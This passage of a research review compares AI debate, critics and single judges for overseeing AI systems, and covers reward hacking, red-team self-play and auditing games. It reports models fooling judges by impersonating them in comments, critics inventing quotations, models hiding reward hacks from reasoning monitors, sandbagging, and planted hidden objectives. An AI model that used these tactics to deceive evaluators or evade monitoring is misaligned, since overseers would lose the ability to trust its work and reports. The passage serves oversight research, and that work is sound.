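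A stricter threshold would not produce this pattern. Under consultancy, the judge in the first pairing endorsed right solutions in about 70% of all cases and wrong ones in 16%. Rejecting more of these solutions at random until misses fell to 8.7% would have raised false alarms by about 32 percentage points. A judge with some skill would reject the least convincing solutions first, so false alarms would rise by less, but they would still rise if any right solution lay between the old threshold and the new one. With so many right solutions in the set, the critic almost certainly raised the judge's ROC curve.

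Consultancy changed the balance between false alarms and missed errors. On the puzzles, judges who heard the proposer's defence raised far fewer false alarms than judges who saw only the answer, but they missed more errors. They made fewer mistakes overall, so the defence carried some information, but it also made them more lenient. In the last pairing, debate seems to have had a similar effect, with slightly more misses and fewer false alarms than consultancy.

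### What the critic and the judge must do

Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for a gain. The critic has to tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge does when it sees only the answer, and the judge has to check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Both conditions held in the three pairings that improved and failed in the other two.

In one example, the programming task was to build a tree (a branching network) whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The proposer's code used the number of nodes as the minimum total, but the true minimum is higher. With three nodes, it is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5. Without a critic, the judge ran the problem's sample inputs and approved the code. When there was a critic, the judge worked out the minimum itself, tried a new input and found that the code failed.

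In one of the unsuccessful pairings, the critic correctly pointed out that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge replied with a table in which the program handled zero as a special case, although the code contained no such case, and approved the program with 99% confidence.

A language model reviewed the transcripts to estimate how often judges did their own checking before reaching a correct verdict. In the three successful pairings, they did so at least 91% of the time under debate. In the other two, the rate was lower under debate than under consultancy, falling from 82% to 31% in one and from 67% to 53% in the other. These judges apparently checked less because a critic was present. No person verified the model's labels, and five pairings are too few to show which of the two conditions matters more.

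The extra computing doesn't explain the gain. Elasky and colleagues gave two of the judges a second consultant that wrote and defended its own solution. One judge's macro-F1 barely changed, and the other's fell by 5.6 points. Adding another advocate is therefore no substitute for an independent check. But the critic was free to agree, so this experiment doesn't show that it has to be an opponent.

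A better judge makes the critic less useful. When the 122B model replaced the 35B model as judge in the first pairing, the gain from debate fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. With the simpler prompt, it fell to 1.9, which was not statistically significant. But the smaller judge scored 0.846 with a critic's opening statement, higher than the 0.801 the larger judge scored when it saw only the answer. An overseer that trusts only the smaller model could get good verdicts by using the larger one as a critic, as long as the smaller model checks its claims.

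Discussion among judges is less promising. In *SLMJury* (2026), small language models discussed whether an answer was right, with no advocate on either side. No discussion beat its strongest member judging alone, and the best one fell 0.8 percentage points short. A single strong judge also took less compute than any of the groups.

Rebuttals added no measurable benefit. In the successful pairings, verdicts after a full debate matched those after the critic's opening statement 94% to 99% of the time. Irving and colleagues had proposed this kind of comparison to test whether a debate has settled, since later statements should by then no longer change the judge's verdict. In the first pairing, stopping after the opening statement also reduced the cost per problem from roughly 6 cents to 2.

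This doesn't contradict the economic result that a rebuttal can make two advisers reveal everything. In that result, the advisers care about the decision, so the threat of a rebuttal changes what they say. The models in this experiment, and in the others in this section, were told to take part but gained nothing from winning, so the threat gave them little reason to change what they said. These experiments test whether a second adviser's information helps the judge, and leave open what models would do after being trained to win. Kenton and colleagues, who did train them, think that debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless designers restrict them.

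### People and AI systems as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 participants. The topics were 10 developments in science and technology that most people know little about, such as mirror life, which would consist of mirror-image versions of biological molecules. About half the participants began with a false general belief about their topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Each participant chose between two more specific statements, went through one debate or consultation, and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters and the consultant, and had no hidden sources to quote from.

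Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, a statistically significant gain, and barely changed with consultancy, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. But the debate group started ten points lower, and some of its gain may be a return from an unlucky start. The percentages imply groups of about 92 and 80 people. At those sizes, the nine-point difference in final accuracy could easily be chance, and 57.6% is not clearly better than tossing a coin.

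Another group gives the result some support. Before discussing the question, its participants read the same kind of debate on their own, and their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0%, though this gain wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests. Across both groups, accuracy after the debate was about 61%.

The judges' confidence also helped indicate which verdicts were right. Only 28% of verdicts had a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, but 75% of those were right. An overseer could act on those verdicts and use the safe default for the rest, which would combine an opposed pair with a cautious rule.

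Results for AI judges were mixed. When Carro and colleagues gave them no particular beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although the drop was not quite significant and was similar with consultancy. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy hardly changed. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, judged a debate between stronger models, and its accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, no better than guessing.

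Carro and colleagues also instructed some AI judges to hold true or false beliefs. Debate made Claude Sonnet 4 slightly more accurate when its assigned belief was true and less accurate when it was false, so debate mostly reinforced the assigned belief. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better, with its overall accuracy rising from 50.3% to 60.1%.

In 2025, Rahman and colleagues had found a smaller gain for human judges. Accuracy on the COVID-19 claims rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy, over 448 sessions of each. The debaters could cite reference sources, and the judges could question the debaters. The 896 sessions are not independent observations because they came from only 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones.

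Debate had its largest advantage among judges with mainstream views, whose final accuracy was 71.1% with debate and about 56% with consultancy. About half of that gap comes from harm done by the consultant. These judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancy sessions but only 8.6% of debates. A consultant that defended the wrong answer less often would presumably have done less harm. Among the sceptics, the two protocols did not differ significantly.

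AI judges did better in this study than in the later one. GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time after debates, about the same as the human judges. When it adopted the human participants' backgrounds and beliefs, and the debaters could see this information, it was right 78.5% of the time. Part of the difference between the studies may be that several of Carro and colleagues' AI judges were right about 85% of the time or more before any debate, which left less room for good arguments to raise their accuracy and more room for bad ones to lower it.

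### Arguments aimed at the judge's biases

Debate depends on true arguments having an advantage over false ones. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked whether debaters can persuade human judges by other means. They took four detective stories with known solutions and had language models accuse either the culprit or an innocent suspect. Both sides used facts from the same story.

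Liu and colleagues then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit one of four biases:

- Anchoring repeats the information the judge heard first and builds the case around it.
- Verbosity adds length and an extra supporting reason.
- Fallacies, such as a false choice between two options, replace sound steps in the argument.
- Jargon makes ordinary points sound technical or legal.

Each method sometimes supported accusing the culprit and sometimes the innocent suspect. Including four unaltered debates, there were 68 debates in all. The 369 participants each judged one debate and earned a small bonus if they named the culprit.

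The rewriting shifted verdicts towards the side that used it by an average of 8.6 percentage points across the four methods (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for individual methods ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, and none was statistically significant. The shift helped both true and false accusations, so debaters on either side have a reason to learn these methods.

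The size of the effect partly reflects how Liu and colleagues chose the material. They kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the altered side and moved none away from it. They also altered only one side at a time. If both debaters used the same methods, the effects might cancel, or the judge might find it harder to follow the evidence. The study had no consultancy condition, in which the judge hears a single adviser, so the researchers can't tell whether having an opponent reduces the effect of these methods.

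Only 30% of participants could say which side was biased. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else, so recognising the manipulation seems to have helped. Participants who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. A checklist directing judges to such evidence might therefore help, although better judges may be more likely to look for it on their own.

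Speaking order appeared to matter even more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But each story used only one order. The culprit's accuser spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so the difference may come from the stories. Carro and colleagues avoided this problem by having both debaters write at the same time and showing each debate in both orders.

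### Stronger debaters and stronger judges

A method that works with today's models may fail when the gap between judge and debater grows. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured how success at oversight changes with capability in four games. Models were rated on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent should win about one game in 11. Each model had a general rating and, for each game, separate ratings for overseeing and for evading oversight.

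On most of the debate question sets, stronger models were better at judging but no better at misleading the judge as debaters. This is encouraging because an overseer who upgrades the judge gains accuracy without facing more effective deception. On one set of yes-or-no questions, though, stronger models were hardly better at judging either.

In Backdoor Code, which is closer to a single checker, one model plants a hidden fault in a program and another inspects the program for anything suspicious. Greater capability helped the attacker much more than the inspector, because stronger models more often produced a hidden fault that worked. Their working faults were no harder to detect than those of weaker models.

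Engels and colleagues then modelled a chain in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which oversees the next if the first check succeeds. With 400 general rating points between the first overseer and the final system, the estimated chance of success was 51.7% for debate and 10.0% for Backdoor Code. It was 13.5% for a third game, a hunt for a hidden traitor, and 9.4% for a fourth, a simulated escape by an AI system.

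Debate appears to lead mostly because of how the games are scored. A judge who picks a debater at random wins half the time, so debate's 51.7% is barely better than chance, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. The games also involve different tasks, so the figures don't show whether two debaters or one inspector would be better at finding the same fault.

### No comparison with a cautious checker

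These experiments don't compare debate with the single cautious checker described earlier. Their lone advisers try to persuade the judge, and their unaided judges mostly try to be right as often as possible. No experiment sets a checker's threshold by how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

The original judge prompt in Elasky and colleagues' experiment comes closest to a cautious checker. It told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and work through an example of its own. But it also told the judge to reject a solution only if it had a concrete failing input, and to lean towards "correct" when in doubt, which is the opposite of a cautious default.

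Even this limited scepticism had uneven effects. Removing the instructions to be sceptical raised the 35B judge's macro-F1 under consultancy from 0.692 to 0.774, while its score under debate hardly changed. With the instructions, the judge had sometimes invented bugs. It once rejected a correct program for overwriting the last item in a list, although the line above prevented this. Removing the instructions lowered the gpt-oss judge's score from 0.792 to 0.723 when it saw only the answer, partly because more of its verdicts were in an unreadable format. Telling a model to be sceptical can therefore change how well it reasons, as well as its decision threshold.

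The choice of baseline can reverse the result when misses do much more harm than false alarms. In the Opus pairing, debate produced misses in 18.5% of verdicts and false alarms in 0.8%. The judge that saw only the answer, with no critic, had fewer misses (16.0%) but more false alarms (21.0%). At these rates, the judge without a critic does less harm if a miss is more than about eight times as bad as a false alarm. The difference in misses is only three puzzles, so it may be due to chance.

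The frequency of errors matters too. Between a quarter and two-fifths of the solutions were wrong in the three pairings where debate helped, whereas only 1% of the 1,000 code changes are harmful. If the first pairing's error rates carried over to those changes, consultancy would produce about 6.1 misses and 47 false alarms, and debate about 3.3 misses and 46 false alarms. If a miss is as bad as 99 false alarms, debate reduces the total harm from the equivalent of about 650 false alarms to 370. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the total under debate is still about 3,300, and the overseer would do better to reject every change, which would produce 990 false alarms.

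At that ratio, a debate judge needs a stricter threshold as much as a lone checker does. A fair test would set both to the same false-alarm rate and count the misses, as Anthropic does when comparing its classifiers.

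## Training an AI against a critic or against a single judge

The language models in the last section's experiments were not rewarded for winning. But Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train AI systems, and training makes a judge's mistakes more serious. A model that earns a reward whenever the judge approves its answer will produce more of whatever the judge approves, including wrong answers that the judge mistakes for right ones. Researchers use the term reward hacking for cases where a model learns to score well without doing the task better.

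### How training finds a judge's mistakes

Suppose 60% of a model's answers are right, 39.9% are wrong in ordinary ways, and 0.1% are wrong but contain a trick, such as a sentence claiming that somebody has already verified the result. The judge approves 90% of the right answers, 20% of the ordinary wrong ones and 99% of those with the trick. In a very simplified version of training, each round multiplies the share of each kind of answer by its approval rate, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

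| Round | Right answers | Answers with the trick | Judge's approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0.1% | 62% |
| 4 | 99.6% | 0.2% | 90% |
| 40 | 93% | 7% | 91% |
| 67 | 50% | 50% | 94% |
| 100 | 4% | 96% | 99% |

The approval rate rises throughout, so an overseer who watched only the reward would think that training was going well. Testing the judge on the model's original answers would hardly help either, because the model rarely used the trick then. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes the same problem with reward models, which learn from human preferences to score answers. A reward model can fit its data well and still be a poor target for training.

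A stricter judge doesn't necessarily solve this problem. If the judge halved all three approval rates, the shares in the table would stay the same. The overseer has to make the trick succeed less often than a right answer does, and a critic that points out the trick might achieve that.

### Judge reliability with and without a critic

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), an early study of training debaters, used reading-comprehension questions about stories that the judge could see only in quotations. The debaters had to defend assigned answers, so the experiment could show whether training helped the judge but not whether it improved a model's own answers.

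Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied the second question using the generator and critic described in the first section. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training. On its own, the judge solved about 67% of the mathematics problems. The trained model started slightly below that and soon overtook it.

The generator and the critic are the same model with different prompts. The judge votes eight times on each solution, and the two roles split those votes as rewards. In both roles, the model reasons in private before it writes. About half of each batch trains the model as a generator, and the rest trains it as a critic. The researchers use the reference answers only to measure accuracy, not to set rewards.

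| Source of the generator's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Reference answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the reference answers, but that is only about two percentage points, based on three training runs without a critic and four with one. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that the peak is higher with the critic, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because repeated attempts at the same problem aren't independent.

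After the peak, accuracy fell as training continued with the judge alone, but stayed close to its highest level with the critic. This difference matters more than the peak itself because an overseer without reference answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that works only if training stops at the peak is of little use.

Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient. If the judge approves *a* right answers and *b* wrong ones, and rejects *c* right answers and *d* wrong ones, the coefficient is

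(*ad* − *bc*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)(*c* + *d*)).

The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right, and the judge approves 63 of these and 6 of the wrong ones, which gives a coefficient of 0.69. If the generator learns to get 69 right answers and 27 wrong ones approved, its reward (the share of answers approved) rises from 0.69 to 0.96, but the coefficient falls to 0.20. In training without a critic, the judge's coefficient fell steadily as the reward rose, whereas it stayed stable for much longer with a critic.

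Without a critic, the generator learned to fool the judge by inserting comments into its solutions that impersonated the judge or an opponent. About 90% of its solutions did this 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the generator still took mathematical shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed, but it didn't develop the habit of impersonation.

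The critic changed during training too. At first it often conceded that a solution was right, but later it rarely did. It learned to point out steps that the generator had skipped. It also learned to quibble about the wording of problems, though these quibbles seldom won a majority of the votes. Its default prompt told it to be an "Honest Broker" and to confirm correct solutions, but the reward overrode this instruction, and a critic with an openly adversarial prompt came to behave the same way.

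Kenton and colleagues matched generators and critics from different stages of training to see whether the two sides were still improving. Both seem to have stopped improving by about 40% of the way through. The matches showed no clear sign of the cycles that could arise in the solver–auditor game, where each side keeps changing its behaviour in response to the other.

### When the critic fools the judge

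A critic trained to win may also learn to exploit the judge. In preliminary experiments by Kenton and colleagues, critiques had no length limit and grew much longer. Because the judge favoured long critiques, the critic soon won on almost every problem, and the main failure changed from missed errors to false alarms.

Kenton and colleagues fixed this with limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and a penalty that grew with the excess. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive, used bold text and sometimes dominated the game, though the generator's accuracy remained stable. They think hacking the judge is the default result of debate training unless designers restrict the players. But a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error.

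Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with a less encouraging result. Their critic learned to attack every solution in harsh language, whether or not it had found a mistake. In a four-turn version, the critic first agreed that the solution was right, then denounced it in the last turn, when the generator could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more right answers.

The generator's accuracy kept rising anyway. This can happen because training depends on which answers receive more reward, so false alarms matter little if they affect right and wrong answers alike. If the judge approves 10% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones, right answers still receive five times as much reward on average. But such a judge would be useless for deciding which answers to accept after training.

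Kenton and colleagues point out that the other team's model had already mastered most of its easier mathematics problems, and think this is why that team limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens (word fragments). Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and more capable models. The critic also spoke last in their main experiment, so speaking order can't explain the difference in results. The token limit and their stronger judge are more likely causes. Wells and colleagues saw the same tactics when they used a stronger judge, but the tactics took longer to appear. Their published comparison uses a single random seed, so some of the difference could also be due to chance.

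### A weaker judge and dishonest players

Kenton and colleagues then weakened their judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the generator learned to fool this judge very quickly. Adding a critic slowed this down, and adding a rebuttal from the generator slowed it further. With both, the generator became nearly as accurate as the one trained with the normal judge and a critic. Adding a rebuttal did not help when the judge was at full strength.

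The critic facing the weak judge often bluffed by inventing quotations or falsely claiming that the generator had misread the problem. The generator's rebuttal succeeded even though it used bold text, capital letters and accusatory language aimed at the critic. The judge still paid more attention to the mathematics with a rebuttal than without one. In Fluet and Lanzi's model of cross-examination, letting the accused side answer also reduced errors on the same evidence.

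In another test, the prompt told the generator to give a wrong final answer, and in some runs with the weak judge it also told the critic to argue for the wrong verdict. At first, the generator complied and sometimes wrote in its solution that it was supposed to be wrong. It then learned to ignore the instruction, which took roughly the first 20% of training when there was no critic. Its peak accuracy was about the same as with an honest prompt.

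When both players had dishonest prompts, the generator still became about as accurate, but the critic kept inventing errors and the judge became less reliable. These results are better evidence that rewards can override a prompt than that they can remove a hidden goal, because a prompt is easy to unlearn. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this and call the test relatively mild.

### Whether the critic has to learn

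A trained critic could help because it is an opponent, or only because it gives the judge a second reading of the solution. Testing a critic that doesn't learn is one way to separate these explanations. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, neither such a critic nor letting the judge declare a draw worked better than having no critic. They conclude that training the critic alongside the generator is essential.

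In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment reached nearly the opposite result without training any models. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and up to 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model scored the exchanges. To imitate training, they favoured the solutions that won most often, as if the generator had made several attempts and kept the best. They could imitate training the critic in the same way, by favouring its most damaging critiques.

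When the generator faced the judge alone on programming problems, choosing the best of 20 attempts raised its win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding an ordinary critic reversed the drop in accuracy. Making the critic stronger, by choosing the best of ten critiques, had almost no further effect on accuracy. The same was true for formal proofs and visual puzzles. Adding a rebuttal helped on the programs and puzzles but lowered accuracy on the proofs. On the proofs, giving the generator more room to think worked better than adding a debate.

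Both findings may be right, because choosing among attempts is a much weaker test than training. If one answer in a thousand contains a trick, 20 attempts include it only about 2% of the time, whereas training can make it appear in nearly every answer. A fixed critic may cope with a generator's occasional tricks but fail once the generator learns what that critic overlooks. Gould and colleagues raise a similar possibility, and say that their main comparison, on 28 questions, can't show whether strengthening the critic helps. Their debaters also had no private reasoning. A critic would sometimes list several supposed flaws and withdraw them before finding a real one, which made the judge suspicious of it.

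The judge limits what any critic can achieve. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues used reference answers to train the critic. It learned reasonably well to classify solutions as right or wrong. But when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge's votes were noisy or hard to change. A critic may therefore be able to identify wrong answers long before it can convince the judge.

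### Pessimistic rewards for a single judge

An overseer can also keep a single evaluator and lower the reward for answers whose scores are uncertain. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) traces such methods back to 2022. Some use a lower bound on the score. Others have several reward models score each answer and treat differences between the scores as a sign that the answer is unlike the models' training data.

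Suppose four reward models each give one answer a score of 0.6. They give a second answer 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. The second answer has the better average, 0.7, but the worse minimum. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that both rules are special cases of one formula,

−β log E[e^(−*r*/β)],

where *r* is the score, E is the average over the reward models and a smaller β means more pessimism. When β is very large, the formula gives the second answer its average of 0.7. At β = 0.5 the reward is about 0.56, already below the first answer's 0.6. At β = 0.1 it is 0.24, and it approaches the minimum of 0.1 as β shrinks. A third common rule, which subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average, is an approximation to the same formula.

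*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) applies the worst-case rule to every reward model in a range that fits the data, much as Bengio and colleagues' guardrail keeps every plausible theory of harm. These rules can change which of two answers ranks higher, which a stricter threshold cannot do, so they may improve the judge's ROC curve instead of only moving the judge along it.

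There is good evidence that pessimism helps when choosing among finished answers. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a small language model write up to 512 answers to each question and used a reward model to pick one. They also trained a second network, using only the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. Its predictions are worse for unusual answers, so they subtract a multiple of the prediction error from each answer's score, a penalty they call caution.

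| How the answer is chosen | GSM8K, best result | GSM8K, 512 answers | MATH-500, 512 answers | BIG-Bench Hard, 512 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3% | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward model with caution | 82.6% | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Caution alone | 81.3% | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

Caution nearly eliminated the drop on GSM8K. But the method in the last row, which ignores the reward model's score and picks the most typical answer, did almost as well on GSM8K and better on the other two tests, where the reward model seems to have done more harm than good. The weakness of choosing typical answers is that a mistake is typical too if the model generating the answers makes it all the time.

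Pessimism can also fail during training. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that conservative training on fixed data can make reward hacking worse when the model later learns from new answers. The conservative training kept the model close to its starting point, which differs from lowering uncertain rewards. Designers had assumed this constraint would make later training safer.

None of these studies compares pessimistic rewards with a critic. Kenton and colleagues tried two other ways of improving a single judge, showing it more or showing it more clearly, and neither helped. In the first, the judge compared two solutions and picked the better one, and the generator learned to fool it even faster. In the second, the generator had to write short numbered steps, which lowered its peak accuracy and made the later decline worse.

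A direct comparison could reuse Kenton and colleagues' set-up and replace the critic with a pessimistic rule for combining votes. The votes would need to come from different judges, because requiring repeated approval from one judge would make the trick spread faster. Suppose one judge votes eight times and the generator is rewarded only if all eight votes are favourable. With the approval rates from the start of this section, and assuming independent votes, a right answer would be rewarded 43% of the time and an answer with the trick 92% of the time. The trick would become as common as right answers in about eight rounds instead of 67.

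Now suppose a second judge also approves 90% of right answers but only half of the answers that use the trick. If both judges have to approve, right answers pass at least 80% of the time and answers that use the trick pass at most 50% of the time, so training would eliminate the trick. Pessimism helps here because the judges make different mistakes. A critic could help even with one judge, if it can recognise the trick and explain it.

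### Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning

The same problem affects evaluators that read a model's private reasoning for signs of cheating. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a small training run, not part of any released model, in which Google accidentally penalized shortcuts in the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

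Words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of reward hacks that the model left unmentioned in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. If the number of hacks also grew by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run without the pressure on its reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

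The penalty did more to stop the model writing about shortcuts than to stop it taking them. Google cites this as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning. A monitor can still read the reasoning and alert a person, as long as its verdicts don't affect the reward. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, neither the judge nor the critic could see the generator's private reasoning, so their verdicts put no direct pressure on that reasoning. A critic that could see it and win votes by quoting incriminating passages would give the generator a reason to stop writing them.

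## Red teams and blue teams

A red team attacks an AI system's safeguards, whereas the critics in the last section attacked one solution at a time and a judge decided each case. An overseer rewards the red team for finding failures in the system or its checks, or for planting failures on purpose, and rewards a blue team for preventing or detecting them. The terms come from military war games.

Neither team argues for a verdict on a live case. When Apollo Research attacked Anthropic's auto mode, for example, no user's command depended on the result. A successful attack is itself proof of a flaw, and a referee can look up which failures the red team planted. The overseer can therefore count misses and false alarms on cases with known answers, which ordinary use rarely provides.

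### Training an attacker and a defender together

Attacker–defender self-play turns this exercise into a training method. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) have one language model play both sides. As the attacker, it rewrites harmful requests to look innocent and harmless ones to look suspicious. As the defender, it answers the rewritten requests. A separate model judges whether each request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the defender refused.

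The defender gains by refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and the attacker gains whatever the defender loses. The attacker can win by causing either a miss or a false alarm, so the defender can't succeed by refusing everything.

For the theory, Liu and colleagues simplify this to a single score, *r*, which is −1 for an unsafe answer and zero or more for a safe one. The defender maximises the average of *r* and the attacker minimises it. In equilibrium, the defender answers every prompt safely. If some prompt led to an unsafe answer, the attacker could send it every time and bring the defender's average down to −1. The defender could then do better by refusing everything, which scores at least zero, so the two sides would not be in equilibrium.

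If the defender's answers vary, this argument guarantees safety only on average, as Wen, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *MAGIC*. Suppose the defender answers a certain prompt very well 90% of the time, scoring 1, and unsafely the other 10%, scoring −1. Its average on that prompt is 0.8. If the attacker has another prompt that holds the defender to 0.5, it never sends this one, so nothing pushes the defender to fix its answer. Wen and colleagues therefore use a stricter concept, the subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the defender must respond as well as possible to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. A refusal never scores below zero, so at this equilibrium the defender never gives an unsafe answer.

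Both guarantees are only as reliable as the judge's labels. If the judge labels an unsafe answer as safe, the attacker gets no reward for provoking it, and neither side has a reason to change.

Training may also never reach an equilibrium. Liu and colleagues say their theorem describes one but does not guarantee that training will converge to it. Their actual rewards also include extra terms, such as one for keeping a harmless request harmless. Wen and colleagues consider an exact equilibrium generally unattainable for language models because there are too many possible texts. They approximate it by training one side with the other frozen, then swapping.

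*DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this kind of training goes wrong. The attacker settles on a few attacks that work well, and the defender forgets how to resist attacks it used to handle. Each problem worsens the other, since a defender trained against a narrow range of attacks learns only a narrow range of defenses. The two sides can then settle into a stable pattern that makes the defender look safer than it is.

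### What self-play has achieved

Liu and colleagues trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows three versions of the largest, a Qwen model. One learned only to defend, against a fixed set of attacks, and another learned through self-play. Both also trained on ordinary conversation so that they would remain useful.

| Version | Harmful answers to disguised harmful requests | Failures to answer harmless requests, disguised | Failures to answer harmless requests, plain |
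|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.2% | 0.8% | 4.4% |
| Defender trained alone | 50.5% | 1.2% | 3.1% |
| Self-play | 37.2% | 3.1% | 3.7% |

Self-play reduced harmful answers by 13 percentage points more than training on fixed attacks did, but the self-play model also refused slightly more harmless requests. Refusing an extra 2% of requests at random would have reduced harmful answers by only about one point. Still, without comparing the models at equal rates of refusing harmless requests, it is hard to say how much of the gain came from having an opponent.

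The trained models were still far from the equilibrium in the theorem. An automated attacker that used multi-turn conversations succeeded on 66% of its harmful tasks against the self-play version of this model, compared with 76% against the original. This was a hard test because self-play had trained the model only on single exchanges. For two other automated attackers, which used single prompts, success rates fell from 21.8% to 10.8% and from 17.0% to 10.5%.

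Researchers disagree about whether one model should play both sides. Wen and colleagues use two models, because opposite goals conflict in a shared one. Liu and colleagues use one model and reduce this conflict by scaling the rewards separately for each role. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) also uses a single model, with an outside judge scoring each answer from 1 to 5.

Either way, the attacker needs training. Wen and colleagues found that an ordinary model often refuses to act as the attacker, and *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) reports that models without safety restrictions aren't automatically good at attacking. An overseer who tests a defender against an untrained attacker may therefore overestimate the defender.

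### Searching for planted failures

In an auditing game, the red team plants a failure and the blue team tries to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an influential one in 2025. Their red team trained a language model to exploit known errors in the reward models that score such systems, and not to reveal this objective. The blue teams, who knew none of this, used methods that included testing the model's behaviour, examining its internal workings and analysing its training data. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, several teams found the objective, but success depended heavily on seeing samples of the training data. The team without access to the data failed.

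People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes giving the same game to AI agents, which can start afresh each time. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on its early guesses. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agents, so they might do worse on a new one.

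The blue team's success rate depends as much on how the red team plants a failure as on how the blue team looks for it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to users or a secret political loyalty. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right 35.5% of the time when the investigator could only chat with the model, and 58.0% of the time with the best additional tool. With that tool, the investigator succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but much less often on models that had learned from examples of the behaviour.

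None of these figures includes false alarms, because there was something to find in every model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) added innocent models. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test, for instance so that a dangerous model looks harmless. The red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. It also gave some models odd but harmless habits, such as switching languages partway through an answer. To win, the blue team of three or four people had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagger was sandbagging and at most 50% confident that each innocent model was.

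After 160 person-hours, the blue team had classified one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three innocent models, and the only model it judged fit for release was one of the two sandbaggers. In a second phase, with another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models, it classified two correctly. Declaring every model innocent would have gotten three right. Five models are too few for a reliable error rate, but the blue team's suspicion clearly wasn't a safe substitute for skill, since it produced false alarms without preventing misses.

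Anthropic's auditors did much better against models that nobody had trained to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An AI agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher who audits models for real releases had two hours to review the results. The researcher classified all five models correctly. The agent's summaries and average scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs, because the few damning conversations were far outnumbered by thousands of merely odd ones.

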